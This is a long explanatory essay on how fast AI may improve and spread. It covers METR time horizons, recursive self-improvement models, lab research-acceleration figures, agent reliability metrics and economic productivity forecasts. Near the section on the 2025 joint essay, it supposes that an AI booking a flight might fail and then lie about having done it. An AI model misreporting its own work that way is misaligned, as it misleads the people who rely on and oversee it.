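In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The method works best when a program can check the result, for example by running tests on code. For ordinary training on text, researchers have published curves that show how extra compute reduces a model's errors. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel said to Amodei that no such curve is publicly known for reinforcement learning. Without one, outsiders can see that the method works but can't estimate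 how much more it will improve models.

Developers can also spend more computation while a model is in use, by letting it reason longer or running several copies at once. This use of computation is growing fast inside AI companies. By October 2026, OpenAI was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5 earlier in the year, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of the company's figures. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, up from $1,500 in September.

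### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of what these inputs produce is METR's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed on half of tasks. The agent itself may take much less time or much more.

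METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR's range of uncertainty extended above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. It also reports that the horizon falls to 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, if the agent has to succeed 80% of the time.

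The measure has become harder to use as models have improved. METR (2026) noted in February that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. When an agent can do nearly all of them, it is hard to tell from the results where it would start to fail. In January 2026, METR revised the set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. Two months later, METR reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis.

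If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every *d* months, its length after *t* months is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

where h₀ is the starting length. The table starts from 4 hours and looks 24 months ahead. The numbers are illustrative, chosen to show how much depends on the doubling time.

| Assumption | Doublings in 24 months | Task length after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | 6 | 256 hours, or more than six working weeks |
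| Doubling every 7 months | About 3.4 | About 43 hours, or just over one working week |
| Static view | 0 | 4 hours |

An error in the starting length affects the forecast much less than an error in the doubling time. METR's 20% correction amounts to about a third of a doubling, so it delays the forecast by a little over one month at the faster pace and a little over two at the slower. Requiring 80% reliability adds a longer delay. The difference between 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes is 3.4 doublings, so a company that needs dependable work would have to wait another 14 months at the faster pace or 24 at the slower, provided that both horizons grow at the same rate.

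The formula treats the doubling time as constant. The doubling time should shorten if AI speeds up AI research and lengthen if the inputs run short or the remaining problems get harder.

### How AI could speed up its own development

Recursive self-improvement would work through a loop. A company trains a model that can do part of AI research, such as writing the code for experiments, and runs many copies of it so that its researchers can test more ideas. Some of these ideas make AI software more efficient, so the same chips can train a better model or run more copies of the existing one, and the next round of research starts with more or better AI researchers. As long as people do some of the steps, they limit how fast the loop can run. Once AI does all of them, the amount of research depends mainly on how good the AI is and how many chips it has.

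Even then, progress may not accelerate, because good ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, so that doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers. Progress will then accelerate if and only if each doubling of total research effort to date more than doubles software efficiency.

Progress in AI that improves itself could accelerate explosively, stay steady or gradually slow down, depending on how much efficiency each doubling of effort yields. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and each doubling of effort yields two doublings of efficiency, the second doubling of efficiency will take about 8.5 months and the third about 6. If each doubling of effort yields exactly one doubling of efficiency, every doubling of efficiency will take 12 months. If it yields only half a doubling, the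 second will take 24 months and the third 48, so AI will keep improving but more and more slowly.

Nobody knows whether AI's help with AI research will be enough for progress in algorithms to sustain itself. *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimated this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to the summary in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), each extra point on the index would have to raise the effective amount of research by about 17% for progress to sustain itself, but reports of how much AI helps researchers suggested only about 9%. However, the estimate left out the possibility that better AI might also choose better experiments.

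### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 35% when launching them and 25% when writing the code that serves models to users.

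Part of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks suit an agent and changing what they delegate. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also found that someone had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

According to iXBT, OpenAI's researchers said the main ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people, although some who worked on the first stage of training had developed ideas with an agent. One researcher was not at all confident that people would remain better at judging which ideas deserve attention.

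It's less clear that all this help has made OpenAI's models improve faster. By the company's own version of the Epoch index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% more than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the trend since late 2024. Some of that difference may not be real, because the two figures cover different periods.

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has sped up to 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is higher than the figure Anthropic published because METR included models that the company had not yet released, so anyone who looks only at public models may miss the acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a much smaller speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

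Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own reservations that the index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also deleted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these estimates very little weight, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. If half of a project becomes 12 times faster and the other half stays the same, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times faster. Even if the first half took no time at all, the project would be only twice as fast. OpenAI makes the same point about its own figures, warning that the tasks that are hardest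 to automate will take up more and more of researchers' effort.

### Can AI choose the right experiments?

If agents can already do much of the coding, the pace of AI progress will depend more on research taste, the ability to pick worthwhile problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure the last two of these skills on eight AI research tasks. The model under test describes each experiment in words and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out, so the tested model's programming ability doesn't affect the score. In one task, the model has to select 500 million tokens (fragments of text) from a messy collection of 5 billion in nine languages, to train the best possible small model.

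Twenty-four human experts also did the tasks with the same coding agent and limits, and their best attempt at each task was the standard. A model's score is how efficiently it uses computing compared with that standard. If the expert needs 20 hours of chip time to get a certain result and the model needs 10, the model scores 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while a run with a human expert cost $9,123, including salary.

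The same runs show no acceleration when judged only by the quality of the final results, ignoring how much computing each model used. By this measure, Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models' scores had doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models have quickly become more efficient at matching an expert's result, but their progress beyond it has been much slower. Experts were also better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

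Jaffe and Sherburn then had a model check 540 of the AI's final submissions for original ideas, and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. They also found none among about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. By the same classification, the human experts invented nothing either: 72% of their submissions combined known methods, 20% followed standard recipes and 8% modified an existing method. The AI may therefore have invented nothing because the tasks didn't require it, rather than because AI can only recombine what people have already discovered.

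AI does worse on a test of the wider skill. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI with the papers that researchers in four fields went on to write. Agents could often find the directions a field was working on, but were much worse at turning them into the specific approaches that researchers pursued. This test partly rewards agreement with other researchers, so a good idea that nobody else had would count against the model. Experts also disagree about which ideas are good. Anthropic looked for cases on which people agree when it built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, but it estimates that human researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time.

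The TasteVal result would change forecasts a good deal if the trend continued and applied to research at the leading companies. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their figure into the AI Futures Project's model and kept Daniel Kokotajlo's other assumptions, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes, among other things, that AI is improving just as fast at choosing problems, which TasteVal doesn't measure.

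When they also added their figure to Cunningham and colleagues' economic model, progress became self-sustaining across most of the plausible range, but only if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of spending still went to human researchers, progress was self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the spending. A modest amount of remaining human work could therefore determine whether AI progress becomes self-sustaining.

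### What could slow progress down

The conditions that allowed computing to grow 1,000-fold can't all be repeated. Chip factories could switch from video game chips to AI chips only once, and developers can collect the existing digital text only once. Another 1,000-fold increase would require many new chip factories and power stations, which take years to build. Second Thoughts predicts that some of these early advantages will eventually run out.

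METR found no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. But it said it had no confidence in this conclusion, and it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study. A loop of self-improvement could in principle continue on a fixed number of chips by making the software more efficient, so a chip shortage would not necessarily stop it.

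Experiments are a more direct limit on the loop. Testing an idea for training a large model may take weeks on thousands of chips, and even a brilliant AI researcher would have to wait for the result. Better judgement helps because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the ability to predict results separately and found slow, steady improvement. Models have closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

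Companies might also decide to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September Amodei urged the industry to improve its models more slowly, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that a partial slowdown may achieve less than it seems to. After the company restricted work on its Astra model, the computing used for Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved most of the freed computing to other models, and the total hardly changed.

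### Why Narayanan isn't losing sleep

In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan took recursive self-improvement seriously but argued that people expect too much to follow from it. He distinguished four achievements: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a human, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He said that none of these implies another, although many people in AI treat the last three as following almost automatically from the first.

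Narayanan's main reason is that AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to check. Self-improvement might therefore make models faster and cheaper to run, since speed and cost are easy to measure. Creativity isn't easy to measure, and researchers don't agree on how to test for it. Narayanan suggested that people build ideas from a small number of basic concepts and improve their mental picture of a problem as they work, which is why sleeping on a problem can help. He said today's AI can't do this, but he presented his explanation as hypotheses that researchers still need to test.

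He also argued that the hardest limits are outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment often needs trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, and computation cannot replace them. Some tasks may have no better solution to find. Chaos theory rules out a precise weather forecast a year ahead, and Narayanan thinks a surprising number of other tasks are similar.

The argument about medical trials is a convincing reply to anyone who expects superintelligence to cure cancer within months. It is weaker against the claim that AI itself will improve quickly, because AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers and don't have to wait for patients. The argument about checking results is more relevant to that claim, and it also fits the mathematical proofs of October and November, since a computer can verify a proof. The proofs fit less well with his remark that language models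 seemed nowhere close to the famous moments of insight in science.

Narayanan's colleagues have since tested AI on research that has no clear score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how they gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, with thousands of dollars and six days to answer them. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' results and firmly rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them after weak tests, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first day. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, so they might have preferred their own approach.

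Jaffe and Sherburn approached the same problem by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Narayanan therefore seems right that AI does worse when it can't check its own work. But the newer model was still far ahead, and the two fell by similar proportions, so there is no sign that progress is slower on unclear problems. Four tasks provide only weak evidence, but it bears directly on what the two camps disagree about.

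### Two forecasts from November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel used to think that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he said he had changed his mind, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Buntz reports in *As AI bubble talk grows* that Patel now thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. Patel also expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*.

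Two weeks later, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

The ten-year gap between the 2030 and 2040 forecasts overstates the disagreement, because one is for matching experts and the other is for automating all work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the wording of a forecast can matter. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, it was 2116. Prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power mostly put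 human-level AI in the 2030s. Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, though, since people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data also reach very different conclusions.

Patel and Erdil disagree about the next two or three years. Patel treats the progress in mathematics as a preview of progress in AI research. That comparison may be wrong if mathematics is easy for AI because its results can be checked, since much of AI research is harder to check. Even so, assigning a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 is far from a static view.

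Evidence favouring one of them could arrive well before 2030. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with late forecasts should reconsider if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own. Starting from 4-hour tasks, AI would reach 80-hour tasks, or two working weeks, in about 17 months if task length doubles every four months, and in about 30 months if it doubles every seven.

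## If AI changes quickly, must society change quickly too?

Suppose Patel is right and AI matches the best human experts in every field by 2030. Hospitals, law firms and factories would still work much as before on the day it happened. Someone would have to build products from the new models, people would have to learn to use them, and organisations would have to rearrange their work. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for the normal technology view depends on these steps being slow. They expect AI's capabilities to improve quickly but society to take decades to absorb them.

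### From a new method to a changed workplace

In their founding essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from people's decisions to adopt them. Narayanan's slides on the essay set out a chain of four stages. The table gives his examples from software and places each limit he lists beside the stage it seems to affect most.

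| Stage | Example from software | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas, and AI needs feedback from real use |
| Products | A coding agent | A model that usually works is not yet a dependable product |
| Early use | Individuals build simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
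| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Methods can improve very fast when a computer can supply all the practice. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human after about three hours of training. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, points out that self-driving cars have to practise in painstaking trials on real roads. Their development took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many other fields to resemble driving. AI has already learned from the internet, and much of the remaining knowledge is either secret or known to experienced workers who have never written it down.

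People use AI models through products, so a model's abilities matter only once someone has built them into a product. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but answering exam questions isn't a lawyer's job. Even a useful ability can go unused if the product hides it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began switching to such a model automatically.

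Early users then have to find out what a product is good for. Programmers began with "vibe coding", in which they describe a program and largely trust what the AI writes. They later developed more careful methods for serious software. Learning takes longer where mistakes are dangerous. The hospital software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

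Narayanan and Kapoor think adaptation is the slowest stage, because it often requires many people to change together. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks are obvious. In software, Narayanan imagines, adaptation might mean that companies stop buying programs made for millions of customers and have AI write their own. He calls this speculation. In July 2026 he said that adaptation had not really started, even among programmers.

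Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one massive engine, and gears and belts carried its power around the building. Owners first replaced only the engine with an electric power source, which didn't work well. They benefited from electricity only after they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says that this took 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers. He expects companies that treat AI agents as "drop-in" replacements for employees to repeat the owners' mistake.

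Suppose, for illustration, that developing a new method takes 2 years, turning it into products 2, early use 6 and adaptation 20, or 30 years in all. If AI made research ten times faster, the first stage would shrink to about ten weeks, but the whole process would still take more than 28 years. If AI also halved the time for adaptation, the total would fall to about 18. Faster AI research therefore changes little by itself, and the total depends more on whether better AI shortens the later stages. Electricity may be a poor guide to this, because a capable AI might help redesign the office that adopts it, which an electric motor couldn't do for a factory.

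### Why deployment matters more than invention

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this chain that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, rather than when a company develops it. A model that can diagnose a rare disease can't help patients, or harm them with its errors, until a doctor consults it. The delay gives doctors, hospitals, insurers and legislators many chances to influence the result.

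They also warn that headline figures can make deployment look riskier than it is. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Doctors who delegated their decisions to a chatbot would have to reckon with malpractice law and their professional codes.

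On this account, news about capabilities should hardly affect anyone's opinion of the normal technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that their essay attracted new interest after GPT-5 disappointed people, since they had never predicted that AI would stop improving. They say an impressive breakthrough shouldn't count against their view either. Evidence against it would have to come from workplaces and the economy, for example if whole professions reorganised themselves around AI in two or three years.

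The claim about deployment is less convincing when an AI company uses its own models internally. In a joint Asterisk essay, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the *AI 2027* team that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor could count internal use as deployment, which would keep the principle intact. But most of the safeguards they rely on, such as customers, courts and regulators, can't respond to what a company keeps secret.

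### Why they deny that AGI is a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is misleading to compare AGI to the first atomic bomb test, as many people in the AI industry do. The test's success was obvious from the explosion, and the bomb changed world politics almost immediately. A company that announced AGI would be relying on one of many competing definitions, and businesses would face the same obstacles to using it as they had before the announcement. Narayanan and Kapoor think people might not recognise AGI even in hindsight.

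Narayanan agrees, in one sense, with those who say AGI is already here. He thinks existing models are good enough to transform the economy once people have made them reliable, connected them to other systems, taught them the unwritten knowledge of each profession and changed the laws that restrict them. He expects this to take perhaps a couple of decades, with or without better models. For the same reason, he rejects the idea of an international race to AGI, because the country that first reached a given level of capability would not automatically get the economic rewards.

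This is a good argument against treating a test score as a turning point. But it rests on the assumption that people will have to remove the remaining obstacles. A system that could learn a profession's unwritten knowledge for itself would remove one of them without human help.

### Are AI agents reliable enough to work alone?

Reliability is one of the obstacles researchers can measure directly. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They circulated an early version in February and presented a revised one in July, after readers spotted a mistake in one of the calculations.

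The team used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 tasks it took from GAIA require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In the τ-bench tasks it used, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative, who talks to simulated customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

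Borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, the team divided reliability into four dimensions and measured them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Run every task five times and compare results, actions and costs | Still low, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Reword instructions, make tools fail and alter data formats | Most models handle failures and new formats well, but rewording still causes trouble |
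| Predictability | Can it tell when it has probably failed? | Ask it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task | Better overall estimates, but mixed results at spotting individual failures |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Have another model inspect the record of its actions | Far fewer violations by recent models |

For consistency of results, the team calculated a score for each task from the share of runs that succeeded, *p*:

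consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds on all five runs or fails on all five. It scores 0.36 if it succeeds on four runs and 0.04 if it succeeds on three. An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest therefore averages 1, while one that succeeds on three of five runs at every task averages 0.04, even though both have 60% accuracy.

The team measured robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy, with the score capped at 1. In one test, tools had a 20% chance of failing. Most agents recovered from these failures, but many did worse when the team only reworded the request. Rewording hurt accuracy more on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead an agent to run a completely different web search.

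Predictability combines calibration, which means that an agent's confidence matches its success rate, with the ability to distinguish successes from failures. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show the user which tasks went wrong. Recent models, especially Anthropic's, have become better calibrated. They have also become better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models have got worse at it.

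The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time but causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Over the two years, accuracy rose steeply, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

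There is good evidence for a lag, but its size is uncertain. The team tested only one software set-up for each benchmark and used only 26 airline tasks. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness tests, so the two-ninths of the overall score that comes from those two tests had little room to rise. On the other hand, the team removed one source of randomness from the models where it could, which may have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. The newest models in the study also predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

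Reliability is distinct from capability in today's AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the two would coincide in a perfect agent, because an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but no current agent is close to perfect on realistic work, and researchers keep devising harder tasks. How much an agent's unreliability matters depends largely on whether a person checks its work. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten and fails unpredictably may be helpful to a programmer who reviews its code, but could be unacceptable if it issued refunds by itself. Narayanan's rule of thumb is that an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling high-stakes tasks.

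### How far has AI spread?

The number of people who use AI is weak evidence of how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That estimate is more than two years old, so it is a poor guide to present use. The personal computer had reached only 20% of adults after three years, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a computer was expensive, whereas anyone can try a chatbot. They also give little weight to ChatGPT's gaining 100 million users in two months, because curious people will try anything that gets enough publicity. It apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

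Software development, where AI has spread early, is a better test of how heavy use affects a profession. Coding agents speed up writing code, but Narayanan argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that they don't shorten the work of deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result, which may even be growing. He and his colleagues also looked at companies that had blamed AI for layoffs and found that all of them were under financial pressure. Translation is a more extreme example. AI was almost as good as human translators nearly a decade ago, yet their employment has stayed roughly stable, partly because there is almost no limit to what people might want translated. But stable employment doesn't prove that the work itself has changed slowly, since someone who now spends the day correcting a machine's drafts still counts as a translator.

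Slow adoption so far doesn't help much in deciding between the two dynamic views, because *AI 2027* also predicts that industries will hand over tasks slowly until strong AGI is close. It is better evidence against the prediction that the first chatbots would transform most workplaces within a year or two.

### Faster routes through the chain

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that diffusion is slow in safety-critical fields but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact. These claims are compatible, because diffusion may take decades in most of the economy while a few important effects arrive much sooner.

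Seth Lazar gives specific reasons to expect such effects in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Most of society already runs on software from companies that build or finance advanced AI, so a new model can reach billions of people through an ordinary update. Microsoft puts OpenAI's models into Copilot, and Amazon used Anthropic's Claude to upgrade Alexa. Many start-ups have also designed products around abilities they expect future models to have, and can launch those products as soon as the models exist. Lazar expects diffusion to be uneven, with very powerful systems appearing overnight in some areas and much later in others.

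Narayanan and Kapoor answer by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. A billion people can have access to a tool without using it, as the neglected thinking models showed. But the same example also supports Lazar, because one update to ChatGPT then changed the habits of a great many people without any effort on their part. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. It has also taken away the years people once had to get used to a new technology before they could afford it.

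Their answer works best for productivity gains, which usually require people to reorganise their work. It works less well for effects that require only a person and a chatbot. For example, AI companions could become popular, and some users could develop delusions, without any company reorganising first.

Attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), their reply to Derek Thompson, who accepted the normal technology view of jobs but not its reassuring view of risk. Their case about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on society's resilience.

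Kapoor and Narayanan find the history of earlier security tools encouraging. Programs that search software for weaknesses have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. In biology, an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill that a chatbot can't supply. But Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth. They recall that when computer worms were new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

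Slow diffusion may make this problem worse. A hospital has to choose a security product, pay for it, train its staff and fit it to old equipment, while a criminal can start using a new model the day it becomes available. The delays that protect workers from sudden replacement can therefore leave organisations exposed to attack.

Competition could speed up even the stage of adaptation. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that new companies, or countries with few regulations, might adopt AI quickly and take business from more cautious rivals, as Uber did when it disregarded taxi laws. An industry could then change without its older companies reorganising. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that liability, regulation and customers' fear of unsafe products will restrain such companies. Such restraint seems more likely in medicine than in advertising or software, where a mistake rarely injures anyone.

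Strong AGI is the hardest case for the analogy with electricity. When AI automates one task today, people can usually move to another, and the work that AI can't yet do limits the overall pace. Strong AGI could take on the new task too, and would do it better than people. It could also learn how a company works and coordinate with copies of itself, so it might fit into an existing job without anyone redesigning the job around it. Drug trials would still take years and laws would still need votes, but employers would need to adapt much less.

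*Lab vs. Life* reduces Narayanan and Kapoor's position to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI so general that it behaves unlike every earlier technology, and a choice to keep people in charge even when it would be cheaper to leave them out. Narayanan would probably accept the second part, as he says that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would already be dystopian, however well the AI behaved. So the pace of change depends partly on what people decide to permit, which we can't predict from past technologies.

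### What the two camps agreed in 2025

At a workshop in July 2025, several people from both camps tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised that they couldn't. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint essay, which the two groups revised until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November.

They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Before then, people whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to switch to others. Research will accelerate, but not dramatically, because each automated step leaves another step holding up the work. Industries will hand over tasks gradually as they come to trust AI and build what they need to use it. The *AI 2027* team added that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if it matches top humans in many jobs, but not all, for a long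 time.

They also agreed that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, it would not be a normal technology. For Narayanan and Kapoor, this would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful. They think this is unlikely because they regard strong AGI as a property of a system and its surroundings together, so nobody could complete it inside a laboratory. If it emerged slowly, through long experience in real workplaces, they believe their framework could remain helpful during that process.

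The disagreement is therefore mostly about how soon AI can overcome its remaining weaknesses. Both groups thought it possible that an AI asked to book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website would still sometimes fail at the end of 2029, and then lie about having done it. The *AI 2027* team thinks developers could plausibly fix such faults within five years and probably will within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will take much longer.

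## How much do economic forecasts depend on holding AI's abilities fixed?

An economist who forecasts AI's effect on growth has to put a number on what AI can do. The easiest numbers to find come from past tests of AI, so a forecast can reflect a static view even if the economist expects AI to become more powerful.

The best-known example comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024, he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States by about 0.66% over ten years. TFP measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

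### Where the 0.66% comes from

Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that a cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity in proportion to the size of that part. If a task accounts for 2% of the economy and AI makes it 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%. For AI as a whole:

TFP gain = share of the economy in affected tasks × average cost saving = 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

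Each of these inputs comes from multiplying two numbers, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists. Tasks exposed to AI make up 20% of the economy, and companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of them, which gives 4.6% of the economy. AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%, and labour accounts for 53.5% of their value, which gives a saving of 14.4% of that value.

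The 20% dates from early 2023, when Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge which tasks a language model could help someone do in half the time. The 23% comes from Maja Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, in which programs interpret images, not language models. The 27% is the average of two results. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT, in its first months, cut the time professionals spent on short writing tasks by 40%. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an assistant using GPT-3 helped customer support workers resolve 14% more problems an hour.

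The forecast for the decade to 2034 therefore takes its cost savings from models that were already out of date when the paper appeared. This is where it relies most on the assumption that AI's abilities stay fixed. It relies on that assumption less in the 20% figure, which Acemoglu has since described as the share of work AI could automate by the end of the 2020s, according to a summary of his 2026 essay on the forecast in the business magazine Inc. Russia.

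### Better AI or faster adoption?

If AI affected 20% of the economy and cut costs there by 30%, the gain would be 6% over ten years, or about 0.6 percentage points a year. That is nine times Acemoglu's figure.

A 30% saving would mostly require better AI, because labour costs on the affected tasks would have to fall by 56% instead of 27%. But companies could reach the 20% share with no improvement in AI, by automating every task that Acemoglu counts as exposed. They could also reach it if AI became able to help with 87% of all work and they still automated only 23% of that. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which should make more tasks worth automating. However, companies also have to pay to fit AI into their work and check what it does.

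Economists can get a much higher figure than Acemoglu's without assuming any progress in AI. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year, but they assumed that 60% of the economy was exposed to AI, that 50% of that was profitable to automate, and that the saving was 40%, which gave a gain of 6.8% over ten years. A group of OECD economists put the gain at 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year, according to Conversable Economist's *How much will AI increase productivity* (2025).

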